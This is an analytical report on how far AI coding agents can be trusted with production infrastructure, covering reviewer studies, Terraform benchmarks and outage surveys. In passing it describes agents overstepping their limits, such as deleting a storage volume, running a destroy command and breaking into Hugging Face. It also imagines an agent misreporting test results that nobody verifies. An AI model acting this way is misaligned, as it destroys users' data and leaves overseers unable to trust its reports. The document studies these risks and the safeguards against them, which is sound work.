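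Suppose the agent replaces the firewall rule that lets the checkout page reach its database. The plan passes the automated check because no object of the type "database" changes. The database is intact, but the shop can't sell anything for an hour because the checkout page can't reach it.

The company could add a second rule that rejects any plan to remove a firewall rule from a production database. That would have prevented this outage, but it would also block routine cleanups. The next outage may come from an expired certificate or a wrong network address, and the company will then write a third rule. Rules like these mostly cover accidents that people have already had or imagined.

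### How the Kiro team handles alerts

Amazon's Kiro team lets an agent investigate production alerts and leaves the decisions to people. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an alarm that went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because a model's responses were stalling partway through. The alarm opened a ticket, which started an agent. In under 14 minutes, the agent posted a diagnosis with each claim linked to the query behind it. It narrowed the cause to a software bug or a capacity problem and recommended a next step. The engineer on call read the diagnosis and decided what to do.

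The agent carries out about 250 investigations a month. Of its calls to other systems, 96.9 percent only read information, and its access to the team's AWS accounts is read-only. Only people can resolve a ticket or change its severity. The agent has also begun drafting repairs, which a person must review.

A high share of read-only actions doesn't make an agent safe, since the agent at PocketOS needed only one request to delete the volume. The restrictions on the 3.1 percent of actions that aren't read-only matter more. In the Cost Explorer dispute of December 2025, an engineer had let Kiro work with a role that had broader permissions than expected. An agent with read-only credentials might conclude that the best repair is to delete and recreate an environment, but it couldn't carry out the deletion.

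Somarouthu's post advertises Kiro, but he admits to problems. The team stores engineers' corrections and feeds them into every later session. The program that collected them once accepted any pending text, and a bad "lesson" could mislead many investigations.

Anthropic's build-system team gives its agents somewhat more power. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes one agent that investigates failures and another that has an engineer's permissions and gradually shifts traffic to new versions, or back if it detects a problem. Every pull request still has a named human owner and needs approval.

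### Hochstein's objection

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, answered Tane a day after Tane's post appeared, in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. Hochstein (2026) accepts that agents will fix many incidents, but he worries about the one they can't fix.

He treats an on-call agent as a control system, like an autopilot. A controller has to be complex enough to handle the many states its system can enter, which is why agents might be good at this work. But he thinks agents may be the most complex software ever built, and complexity makes a system harder for people to understand when it fails. He also doubts that better models will be easier to predict. The agents that broke into Hugging Face pursued their goals in ways that no reasonable colleague would have.

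Tane assumes that an agent facing a problem it can't solve will page a person. Hochstein thinks it may instead try a repair that makes things worse, then try another. The people who eventually step in then have to understand both the original fault, which was already too hard for the agents, and everything the agents have done since. They may also have to work against agents that are still making changes.

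This is a forecast, and Hochstein doesn't cite an outage that happened this way. But much simpler automation has already caused something similar. In October 2025, by paddo's account, two copies of an AWS program that manages network addresses got out of sync. One applied an old plan, and the other deleted the record that had just gone live as part of its cleanup. An important AWS database service was down for nearly three hours, and other services were affected for about fourteen. No AI agent was involved, and each copy was doing its normal job.

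Companies are selling agents with a larger role in incidents. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reports that in December NeuBird introduced an agent that acts as incident commander, directing the response and bringing in people when it needs their judgement.

The best reply to Hochstein is that a safeguard can work without anyone predicting what the agent will do. Deletion protection blocks a deletion request whatever the agent's reasoning. As Hochstein himself says, his scenario also requires agents that can change production without asking. The Kiro team's agent mostly can't, yet it still does the work that engineers would otherwise be woken up to do. For agents that do make changes, André Balleyguier of Anthropic suggested at a Vercel event that companies decide whether to allow each action based on whether they could undo it and how much damage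 it could do. For example, a company could let an agent restart one server but not touch a database. It could also make the agent stop and page someone after one failed repair, and give engineers a single switch that revokes the agent's permissions.

This addresses the worst version of the scenario but leaves part of the problem unsolved. Ten reversible actions can add up to a state that nobody knows how to reverse. A read-only agent can also do harm, because an engineer who reads its confident but mistaken diagnosis at a quarter to three may carry out the damaging repair. Grigorev let his agent run the destroy command because its reasoning sounded right.

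### Who answers for a limit

With automated checks, people make their decisions earlier, when they configure the checks. Consider a shop that handles 100,000 checkouts a day, of which 0.5 percent normally fail. Its rollout software reverses any change that pushes failures above 2 percent. If an agent's change raises failures to 1.8 percent, the software leaves it in place, as configured, and 1,300 more customers a day can't pay.

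Whoever set the threshold at 2 percent may have had a good reason, since a threshold of 0.6 percent would reverse harmless changes whenever the numbers fluctuated. That person or their manager can explain the choice to the people who lost sales, but the engineer who started the agent probably can't.

In some ways, it is fairer to hold people responsible for the limits they set than for the changes they approve. Someone writing a rule usually has days to think about it and can test it on last year's plans to see what it would have stopped. Blaming them for every harmful change that gets through would still be unfair, and nobody would volunteer to write rules on those terms. Blame depends on what they could have foreseen. The first outage from a replaced firewall rule might surprise a careful team. If the team then leaves its automated checks unchanged and the same thing happens again, it has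 accepted that risk, whether or not anyone wrote the decision down.

AI may end up writing the rules too. HashiCorp suggests that security teams generate rules from their compliance requirements instead of writing each one by hand. An agent's rule against deleting databases could fail to cover replacements, which also delete the original database, and every plan it wrongly passed would look approved. So someone still has to read the rules, which is more manageable than reading every change because a company might have a few dozen rules and thousands of changes.

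The limits also stay in place after the people who set them have left. An engineer may choose a 2 percent threshold for a small shop and then leave the company. Three years later, the shop is ten times larger and agents make most of its changes. If the company hasn't made anyone else responsible for the threshold, nobody can explain after an outage why it was still 2 percent.

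## Can human reviewers catch the mistakes?

Making an engineer answer for an agent's change is fair only if the engineer had a real chance of recognizing a bad one. People who hold the deployer responsible assume that a competent engineer has that chance, while people who would replace human review with automated checks think most reviewers no longer do. Researchers have studied this question for ordinary program code but hardly at all for infrastructure plans, so most of the evidence applies to infrastructure only indirectly.

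### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", a paper about people who supervise automated industrial processes. Designers automate the routine work and leave a human operator to step in when the automation fails. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises her argument that routine work gives operators the experience they need to step in. Automating that work therefore leaves them to handle the hardest problems with the least practice.

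An engineer who writes firewall rules every week learns which addresses a reporting service uses and what a normal plan looks like. If an agent writes the rules for a year instead, the engineer may not look closely at any of them until one causes an outage.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that Bainbridge's evidence is industrial and older than modern AI, so it applies to code review only by analogy. Code reviewers can also take more time than plant operators, who may have to react within minutes. A reviewer can leave a pull request open until the next morning if the employer allows it.

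Later researchers described a related problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendation instead of looking for information and judging it independently. Trust, workload and the system's reliability affect how strong the bias is. Reliability can make a reviewer less careful, because checking an agent that is right 98 times out of 100 rarely turns up a mistake. People also monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else, according to research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026).

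### What reviewers found in human-written code

Even when people wrote all the code, reviewers mostly commented on things other than bugs. Farrag and Saber collect the best-known figures. In 2013 Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird sorted 570 review comments at Microsoft by subject. Only 14 percent were about defects, the fourth largest of nine categories, while 29 percent suggested improvements to the code. "Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs", by Czerwonka and colleagues, reports that about 15 percent of comments pointed to possible defects and at least half were about making the code easier to maintain.

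Neither study measured how many bugs the reviewers missed. Reviewers who caught every bug could produce the same percentages if the code contained few bugs and they often commented on variable names.

McIntosh and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of review by comparing reviewer participation with the number of defects found after release in three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. Parts of the software with low participation, including those where reviewers approved changes without discussion, had more defects. This is a correlation, and people may avoid discussing code that nobody understands. Still, it suggests that review helps when reviewers take part.

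Bacchelli and Bird also found that reviewers struggled most with understanding the change. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that a reviewer can often comment on naming or documentation after reading only the changed lines, but has to understand how the whole change behaves to find an error in what the code does. Unrelated edits in the same pull request make the error easier to miss.

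Drosos and colleagues studied 360 bugs in infrastructure code and found that the fixes changed only eight lines on average (cited in *TerraProbe*, 2026). A reviewer may therefore be able to read the faulty lines in a minute but not know enough to see what is wrong with them.

### Do people understand the code an AI writes for them?

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether people who program with AI understand the result. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers two short tasks using a Python library that none of them knew. Half could use an AI chat assistant that could write the complete solution, and half worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz without help. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group didn't complete the tasks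 significantly faster.

The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find and diagnose an error. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the developers without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them on their own. Bainbridge makes a similar point about practice.

The results also varied with how people used the assistant. Four developers who pasted in its code took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 percent. Two others also had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it. They took 24 minutes and scored 86 percent. With groups this small, the two who asked questions may just have been better programmers. If the difference holds up, though, understanding the code took only four and a half more minutes.

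The assistant in that trial was GPT-4o, a chat model from 2024. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because an agent's user spends less time working out what to ask.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their files. The others wrote most of the code themselves, with help from a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent's users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they scored much lower on questions about their own code. When all the students then had to extend their games without the agent, those who had used it did little better than the rest, despite starting with better code.

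Students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time averaged 78 percent on the comprehension questions, against 62 percent for those who let edits through automatically. The careful students had also done better on a background quiz, so care may not explain the whole difference. The careful students still scored below the average for students who had used the chatbot.

People also feel less ownership of code that an AI wrote. In the student experiment in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), participants who used ChatGPT considered 44.6 percent of their submitted code their own, compared with 80.8 percent for those who worked without AI. Under the Linux kernel's rule, contributors must be able to defend everything they submit, including code they may not regard as theirs.

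### How many planted faults people find

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) describes the experiment closest to a reviewer's task. The researchers gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small Java tasks. Each participant solved one task alone, solved another with an AI chat assistant, and only read the description of the third. The researchers then planted four or five faults in each solution, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and asked participants to find them. For the third task, they used a solution the participant had never seen.

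| | Own code | Code produced with AI | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| False alarms among the marked faults | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

On these figures, AI seems worthwhile for the people who used it. It cut the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to under 15, and they later needed only half a minute longer to search for faults. However, the tasks were tiny, and some participants who noticed little difference in their understanding expected a bigger one in larger programs. Ten participants admitted checking the AI's code only superficially.

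Someone reviewing an agent's pull request, or an operator who let the agent work unattended, is usually seeing the code for the first time, like the participants who missed a third of the faults in unseen code. Those participants knew the code contained faults, whereas real reviewers mostly read changes that are fine. But real reviewers can also run the code and look things up, which the participants couldn't do. Because of these differences, 66.9 percent is not a reliable estimate of how many mistakes Terraform reviewers will catch, but they too will probably miss more in changes they had no part in writing.

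Participants spent about 5 percent more time per fault found for each additional year of professional programming experience, although those who rated their own programming skill highly did much better. With 35 participants, the result for experience could easily be due to chance. But *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), which examines professional practice, also concludes that seniority does not reliably make people good at working with AI. A company that requires senior engineers to approve AI-written changes may therefore get less protection than it expects.

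### Errors that pass every check

Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a defect that passed the automated checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others produced evidence of it but misread it.

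*From Delegation to Action Approval* summarises a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which developers found unfamiliar agent-written code hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct. A successful Terraform run can be similarly misleading, because Terraform can apply a rule that opens a database to the internet without reporting any error.

An agent's actions may also leave no trace in the code, as when Alexey Grigorev's agent unpacked the old state file. *From Delegation to Action Approval* notes that researchers know little about whether people who review code carefully are just as careful when an agent asks permission for such actions.

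Some teams let an AI model review the change first. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time. The AI's comments had drawn their attention to what it had flagged.

### Do reviewers become less careful over time?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared earlier and later reviews by the same 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub during 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and the share that asked for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent between the reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. The pull requests had not become smaller, and approval rates for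 human-written ones in the same repositories fell over the period.

Yu and colleagues think the reviewers had probably grown used to approving. They had no measure of code quality, so they acknowledge that the agents may simply have improved. But they argue that reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would still have inspected the code as closely, so the drop in comments points to habit. This argument is weak because reviewers usually comment when they find something to say, and better code gives even a careful reviewer less to comment on.

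In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers were less willing to accept an AI-written change without further explanation than a human-written one, even when both had passed the automated checks. This was true of all eight kinds of change in the survey. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 146 people were less willing to accept the AI version and 21 were more willing. But reviewers who answered sincerely can still approve AI-written changes quickly when forty changes are waiting.

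Some changes get no review. Faros AI found a 31.3 percent rise in unreviewed changes, but the size of the problem is hard to judge without the starting level. If 10 percent of a company's changes went unreviewed before, the same proportional rise would bring the figure to about 13 percent. The engineers who deploy unreviewed changes may have read them, but nobody else has.

### What developers want to keep in human hands

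In *What Should I Do?*, Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026) asked 860 developers at Microsoft where they did and didn't want AI in their work, and condensed the answers into 35 guidelines. A year later, 258 other developers at Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and the drug company Pfizer rated the guidelines for their own kinds of work.

Several guidelines are about exactly the kind of review that is in dispute. These percentages leave out people who were unsure:

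| Guideline | Want to adopt it |
|---|---|
| AI may write infrastructure as code, but must show a readable list of changes before carrying them out | 94% |
| AI must deliver its work in self-contained pieces that a person can review | 92% |
| AI must not modify production, critical infrastructure, security settings or access controls on its own | 86% |
| AI must not certify the quality of its own work | 83% |

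Participants disagreed about how much access AI should have to production systems. One already had AI write scripts for production but did not think the AI should run them. Another wanted agents to have their own identities and production access, as long as a human stayed in control.

Some participants doubted that reviewers could cope with the volume. "Humans are not going to be able to keep up," one wrote, and recommended putting effort into good automated evaluations. Another had a second AI model review each pull request before the team saw it. Choudhuri and colleagues leave open whether that will be enough.

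Only about 8 percent of the Microsoft developers invited to the second survey responded, and people who endorse a rule don't always follow it. But the answers show that many developers want a readable list of changes and the power to stop them, and the deployer's responsibility depends on that safeguard.

### How volume multiplies mistakes

Suppose a team spends 20 hours a week reviewing 100 infrastructure changes, or 12 minutes per change. Two percent of the changes would cause harm in production, and reviewers catch 60 percent of those. The team then adopts coding agents and has to review 400 changes a week in the same 20 hours. Reviewers now have three minutes per change and catch only 30 percent of the harmful ones.

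| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a week | 100 | 400 |
| Harmful changes (2%) | 2 | 8 |
| Harmful changes caught | 1.2 (60%) | 2.4 (30%) |
| Harmful changes that reach production | 0.8 | 5.6 |

The number of harmful changes that get past reviewers rises sevenfold, from less than one a week to more than one every working day. The share of changes that are harmful stays at 2 percent, but there are four times as many changes, and reviewers miss 70 percent of the harmful ones instead of 40 percent. That makes the miss rate 1.75 times as high, and 4 times 1.75 is 7.

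To get back to 0.8 without slowing down, the reviewers would have to catch 90 percent of harmful changes while spending three minutes on each change. Or the share of changes that are harmful would have to fall from 2 percent to less than 0.3 percent, or automated checks would have to stop about 86 percent of the harmful changes before review.

All these figures are invented, and the fall from 60 to 30 percent is the most doubtful. If reviewers still caught 60 percent, 3.2 harmful changes would get through, a fourfold rise. The example also assumes that the 400 changes contain four times as much work as the original 100. If the agent had just split the original changes into smaller pieces, as the guidelines recommend, the number of harmful ones wouldn't necessarily quadruple, and reviewers might catch more of them.

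The additional mistakes result from the decision to quadruple the number of changes without adding reviewers. They would occur even if every reviewer stayed as skilled and conscientious as before.

### The responsibility vacuum

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that reviewers can keep approving changes long after their approvals have stopped meaning much. They distinguish authority, the formal right to make a decision, from capacity, the ability to work out in the time available what a change does and how it could fail. A responsibility vacuum exists when a change goes ahead without anyone having both. Capacity depends on time and access to information as well as skill, so even an excellent engineer may lack it after reviewing a large plan for three minutes.

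They call approval without understanding "ritual review", and nothing in the stored approval distinguishes it from a careful one.

After an outage, an investigator may find that no one understood the change. The reviewer approved it because the automated checks had passed. One of those checks may only have searched the agent's output for the words "tests: pass". If so, everyone relied on the agent's report, and possibly nobody confirmed that the tests had run.

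Romanchuk and Bondar offer no data, and they say their argument needs none. They claim that once changes arrive fast enough, review stops working as a basis for decisions instead of getting gradually worse. A gradual decline seems at least as likely, since a hurried reviewer who can't trace every address in a plan may still notice that Terraform is about to destroy a database.

They also argue that adding automated checks makes the problem worse, because each passed check gives a busy reviewer another reason not to read the change. The checks may leave reviewers with less understanding of what the team is deploying, but they won't necessarily lead to more outages. Suppose the team with 400 changes adds a check that blocks half of the eight harmful ones. Even if the reviewers then stopped reading altogether, four would reach production, down from the original 5.6.

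Romanchuk and Bondar see three options, each with a drawback. A company can limit the number of changes to what its reviewers can understand, but lose much of the speed that agents offer. It can make someone responsible for a batch of changes or a whole system, but that person has to accept risks they haven't examined individually. Or it can let the software deploy changes without human approval and treat the results as the organisation's liability.

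The first option keeps the deployer's responsibility meaningful. The second suits those who would rely on automated checks, because whoever answers for a system can also answer for the limits it enforces. As with Matthias's responsibility gap, someone can still answer for the earlier decisions, here how many changes to allow and how many reviewers to assign.

### The experiment that would settle it

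The best test would be to plant known faults in realistic infrastructure plans and count how many of them reviewers catch. No such study of human reviewers seems to have been published. *TerraProbe* did plant defects in Terraform code, but it tested whether AI models could repair them. It shows that suitable test material is not hard to make.

A good experiment would include several kinds of fault, such as a wrong address range, an overly broad permission, and a harmless-looking edit that forces Terraform to replace a database. It would vary the time allowed and the size of the plan, perhaps from 10 resources to 200. It would compare experienced reviewers with novices. It would also compare people who know the system with people who don't, because Grigorev knew Terraform well and still lost his database.

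The faults would also have to be rare. Oertel and colleagues told participants to look for faults, which probably made them more alert than someone on their fortieth routine approval. But if only 2 percent of plans are faulty, a reviewer has to read 500 of them to see ten faults. At five minutes each, that takes more than 40 hours per person, which may be why nobody has run such a study.

A large company could test its reviewers more cheaply by slipping faulty plans into its normal review queue and making sure no one can apply them. It would have to tell reviewers that such tests happen, though not when, and promise not to punish those who miss a faulty plan. Otherwise, reviewers would have good reason to see the tests as a trap.

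Suppose experienced reviewers caught 90 percent of the faults in plans with 10 resources but only 40 percent in plans with 200. The company could reasonably hold an engineer responsible for faults in a short plan, but would have to split long plans or rely on automated checks. If reviewers missed most faults even when they had short plans and plenty of time, a lighter workload would not be enough, and blaming an engineer for approving a bad change would be hard to justify.

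## Do AI-written changes fail more often?

The amount of harm that gets past reviewers also depends on how many mistakes the code contains. If agents write worse infrastructure code than people do, a company has a simple reason to be stricter with whoever deploys it. If agents' code is about as good, special rules have to be justified by the agents' speed, the number of changes they produce, and how few people understand the result.

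A change fails if a maintainer refuses it, Terraform rejects it, it contains a flaw, or it takes down a service. Researchers have good data on refusals and some kinds of flaw, but almost none on outages.

### What agents submit on GitHub

Barrak and colleagues counted agents' infrastructure changes on GitHub and compared them with people's. They used 14 rules to check every commit for traces of an agent. If a pull request had no traces, they counted it as human unless a bot account had opened it. Some of the changes they counted as human were therefore probably written by agents, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

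Conventional bots opened 31.8 percent of all the pull requests, so separating them from people also mattered. (The paper also gives 32.9 and 35.8 percent, as shares of smaller totals that exclude some or all of the agents' requests.) Projects merged only about half of the bots' requests, mostly because newer version updates had replaced the others. If Barrak and colleagues had counted bots as people, the human merge rate would have dropped from 78.9 to about 69 percent, and every group of agents would have seemed to do better than humans.

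| Who wrote the change | Median lines changed | Merged | Compared with people in the same repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 71 | 78.9% | |
| Agent, undisclosed | 302 | 87.4% | 4.0 points lower |
| Agent, disclosed | 247 | 76.3% | 10.4 points lower |

The typical agent change is about four times as large as a person's, so a reviewer reading at the same speed needs about four times as long.

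Undisclosed agents have the highest merge rate overall, but within the same repository their merge rate is slightly lower than people's. This is possible because developers tend to use them in projects that accept most changes. In repositories with undisclosed agent work, maintainers merged 86.2 percent of people's requests, against 75.6 percent elsewhere. The last column also adjusts for the size of the change, the tool and the month.

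A lower merge rate doesn't show that the code was worse. Barrak and colleagues read 60 refused requests from agents and found only four where the reason for closing explicitly concerned agent-generated work. They found no reason for 27 others. Maintainers may examine a change more closely when they can see that an agent wrote it, or developers may supervise those agents less.

### The matched Terraform changes

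To compare the code itself, Barrak and colleagues paired each agent's Terraform change with a person's change from the same repository, made no more than 90 days apart. Their main analysis covers 2,645 pairs that changed AWS resources. They searched each change for six "sustainability smells", which are signs that a configuration may waste resources or be hard to maintain:

- oversized machines
- several machines with no automatic scaling
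- disks without lifecycle settings
- logs kept for too long
- no shared remote storage for the state file
- too many resources in one file

Agents introduced at least one smell in 10.4 percent of the pairs and people in 10.3 percent. Only the agent did so in 179 pairs, only the person in 176, and both in 95. Dividing 179 by 176 gives an odds ratio of 1.02, where 1 means no difference. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.83 to 1.25, so agents' odds of introducing a smell could plausibly be from 17 percent lower to 25 percent higher than people's.

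This is good evidence that agents are not much worse on these flaws, but the flaws concern waste and upkeep, not outages. An oversized server, for example, wastes money but keeps running. Checking for the six smells would not catch a wrong address range or a firewall edit that cuts the checkout page off from its database.

Of the code smells, failing to store the state file remotely comes closest to an outage risk, since Alexey Grigorev's trouble began with a state file left on his old computer. It was also by far the most common smell. Agents introduced it in 7.7 percent of changes and people in 7.6 percent.

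Whether a change introduced a smell depended far more on the kind of task than on the author. Almost 40 percent of changes that created new infrastructure introduced one, whether an agent or a person wrote them. The figure was at most 2.7 percent for changed settings, repairs and version upgrades. A company looking for these flaws would therefore do better to check all new infrastructure closely than to check all AI-written changes.

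Two other measures are closer to what causes outages and breaches, but neither is conclusive. Undisclosed agents broadened permissions in 14.2 percent of their changes, compared with 9.8 percent for people, though the difference could be due to chance or labelling errors. People's changes risked destroying a resource that holds data more often, in 8.5 percent of cases compared with 4.5 percent for the agents. An AI model labelled the changes, and the sample used to test its accuracy contained only three that carried this risk.

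The study also measures agents and developers together, because a developer may have corrected the agent's work before anyone else saw it. It therefore provides little evidence about agents that apply their own changes.

### Benchmarks without a human in the loop

Benchmarks test models without a developer involved. IaC-Eval, from 2024, has 458 tasks in which a model must write correct Terraform code from a description. Three small open models solved between 2 and 9 percent of them on the first attempt.

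Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, reused 17 of those tasks to test whether models write secure code. The tasks involve AWS storage, encryption keys and private networks. Four small open models and three commercial ones attempted them in May 2026. Each task had six different prompts and each model tried every prompt five times, so each model wrote 510 configurations.

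The commercial models produced valid Terraform 79 to 85 percent of the time. WizardCoder, a small model that had scored 8.9 percent on IaC-Eval, reached 77.8 percent. These new figures don't show how much models have improved on IaC-Eval, because a valid file only has to be well formed, while IaC-Eval also required it to do the job.

Vargas and colleagues then ran two security scanners on the valid files. Trivy looks for misconfigurations, and they counted only those of at least medium severity. Checkov tests compliance with a long list of policies, and a file passed only if it broke none of them. These are the results when the prompt named the required security settings in detail:

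| Model | Valid files, all prompts | Passed Trivy | Passed Checkov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.4% | 92.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 16.4% | 1.4% |

When the prompt didn't mention security, none of the three ever passed Checkov, and only 11 of their files passed Trivy. An engineer who asks for a storage bucket without asking for it to be secure will probably get an insecure one.

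The Checkov scores are less worrying for outages than they sound. The most common failures under the detailed prompts were missing event notifications for storage (583 cases), no copy of the storage in a second region (534) and no logs of network traffic (229). None of these takes down a service, and some companies would leave out all three on purpose. However, a missing copy makes data harder to recover, and missing logs make an outage harder to diagnose.

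The benchmark also has no human comparison. *GENSIAC* (Li, Grella and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found at least one security weakness in roughly 10 to 40 percent of existing infrastructure scripts. Those researchers looked for different weaknesses, such as passwords written into the code, so their figures can't be compared with the benchmark's results.

Single attempts probably understate what a coding agent can do, since an agent can run a scanner and fix what it finds. After GPT-5.4 saw the scanners' output once, 61.4 percent of its revised files passed Trivy, up from 17.7 percent of its valid files in the first round. The commercial models tested are also no longer the newest. But the tasks are easier than real work in one important way, because they start from an empty account, with no live checkout page to disconnect or old state file to load by mistake.

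### What the outage surveys asked

Most claims that AI code causes outages come from surveys of managers. In October, LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders, reported on one by Undo, which sells debugging tools, under the headline *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). It asked 300 senior engineering leaders working on complex, mission-critical software at large US and UK companies, and 81 percent said their organisation had experienced an incident or outage "linked to" its use of AI coding tools in the previous six months.

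"Linked to" is weaker than "causes", and each respondent decided what counted as a link. The 81 percent also isn't adjusted for how many changes each company made. Suppose a company deploys 2,000 AI-written changes in six months, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an incident. The chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86 percent. A company that deployed 2,000 equally safe human-written changes would have the same chance. So the figure could be 81 percent whether AI-written code is worse than human-written code, as good, or better.

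For New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026), Hanover Research surveyed 200 US technology managers, all with a say in buying software, and 78 percent said production incidents had increased over the past 12 months. New Relic also reports that deployments had become more frequent, so incidents could have increased without individual changes becoming riskier.

The report also states that 82 percent of organisations had at least one "production failure" tied to AI code in six months. That figure includes compliance problems, which may not interrupt a service. The claim that AI code brings about 1.7 times as many critical runtime issues comes from outside the survey. New Relic links it to a report by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review.

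New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems, calls the gap between how AI code looks in review and how it performs "the strategic opening for the observability category in 2026". Other sellers have also reached conclusions that suit their products. Lightrun sells tools for debugging code in production, and its *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026), which draws on 200 operations leaders, reports that 43 percent of AI-generated code needs manual debugging there. Qodo sells automated review, and its *AI coding paradox report*, based on 500 people in the US, warns against relying on manual review alone. None of these figures comes with a matching one for human-written code, which a buyer would need to judge whether AI made things worse, though the companies may all be right that AI code causes trouble.

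### DORA's evidence on stability

DORA, a Google research group, surveys software teams every year. According to its *Survey Questions*, it asks respondents to estimate, for example, what percentage of their deployments over six months were unplanned fixes for a bug that users could see. This question is more useful, since a percentage doesn't rise just because a team deploys more.

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on a survey run in June and July 2025, appears to have the latest survey results on stability. It concludes that AI adoption is "currently associated with increasing instability" (quoted in RedMonk, 2025). A year earlier, heavier AI use was also associated with lower throughput, meaning how much software teams deliver and how quickly. By 2025 it was associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability.

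DORA estimated how using AI more would affect a person's results, compared with someone with the same traits, environment and processes. According to RedMonk, the heavier user would report better code quality but also more instability. That combination is hard to explain if the only problem is that AI writes bad code. Google Cloud (2025) suggests that faster development exposes weaknesses later in the process. Without strong automated tests and quick feedback, more changes lead to more instability. Overloaded reviewers could also increase instability, even if agents write code no worse than people do.

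The result is limited because people estimated these percentages from memory, and teams that adopt AI eagerly may take more risks in general. DORA also didn't separate AI-written changes from the rest, so a heavy AI user's failures could have come from handwritten code. Agents had barely started submitting infrastructure changes on GitHub when the survey took place, so it mostly describes an earlier way of working with AI. DORA published a report on AI's return on investment in May 2026, but the summary in DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) mentions no new measurement of stability.

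Other companies' records support the part of the argument about volume. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled with AI, and that the company responded by reviewing its reliability controls, including its ability to roll changes back. CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests, analysed 28 million runs and found that the number of runs rose 59 percent while the share that succeeded fell to 70.8 percent, a five-year low, according to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*. The lower success rate may mean more mistakes, but the checks are catching them, and a failed build normally stops a change before it reaches production.

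### The outages of November 2026

In the week beginning 12 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase and the US National Security Agency, among others, and the Federal Aviation Administration halted flights nationwide. Walker reports in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (2026) that people online quickly blamed AI agents. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems that can write and change code could be contributing.

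The organisations gave other explanations. Microsoft cited a months-old bug, increased traffic and reduced server capacity. The FAA said a flood of network traffic had destabilised old equipment, and Chase blamed an internal software bug. Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb told Walker that the outages had "nothing to do with shipping code with AI".

AI does seem to have contributed to some of these outages by finding security flaws that were then fixed in a rush. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Washington Sun report based on three unnamed people. They said bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had overwhelmed their systems. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also linked the NSA and bank outages to botched patches, according to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini,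 2026). There were also many more flaws to patch, with Microsoft's monthly update fixing about 1,400 in October, compared with about 170 a year earlier.

Finding a flaw is different from writing or deploying the fix, and none of these accounts establishes that an agent did either. If an AI finds a flaw, engineers write a patch, and a manager orders it installed by Friday, the patch may take down a payment system. The AI's discovery led to the patch, but the AI didn't write or deploy it. The manager's deadline is a better place to start an investigation, though it may have been reasonable because attackers have AI tools that can find the same flaw.

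Outages in human-written software are easily mistaken for evidence about AI-written code. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, promises in his subtitle to explain what the outages tell us about "unreviewed AI-generated code". Yet he accepts Microsoft's statement that AI agents had nothing to do with its outage, and he attributes all the failures to systems that people had built and tested in the old way. He argues that if careful work failed, less careful work will fail more. That may be true, but the outages are evidence about human-written software. A manager who followed the news that week could still easily count them in a later survey about AI-linked incidents.

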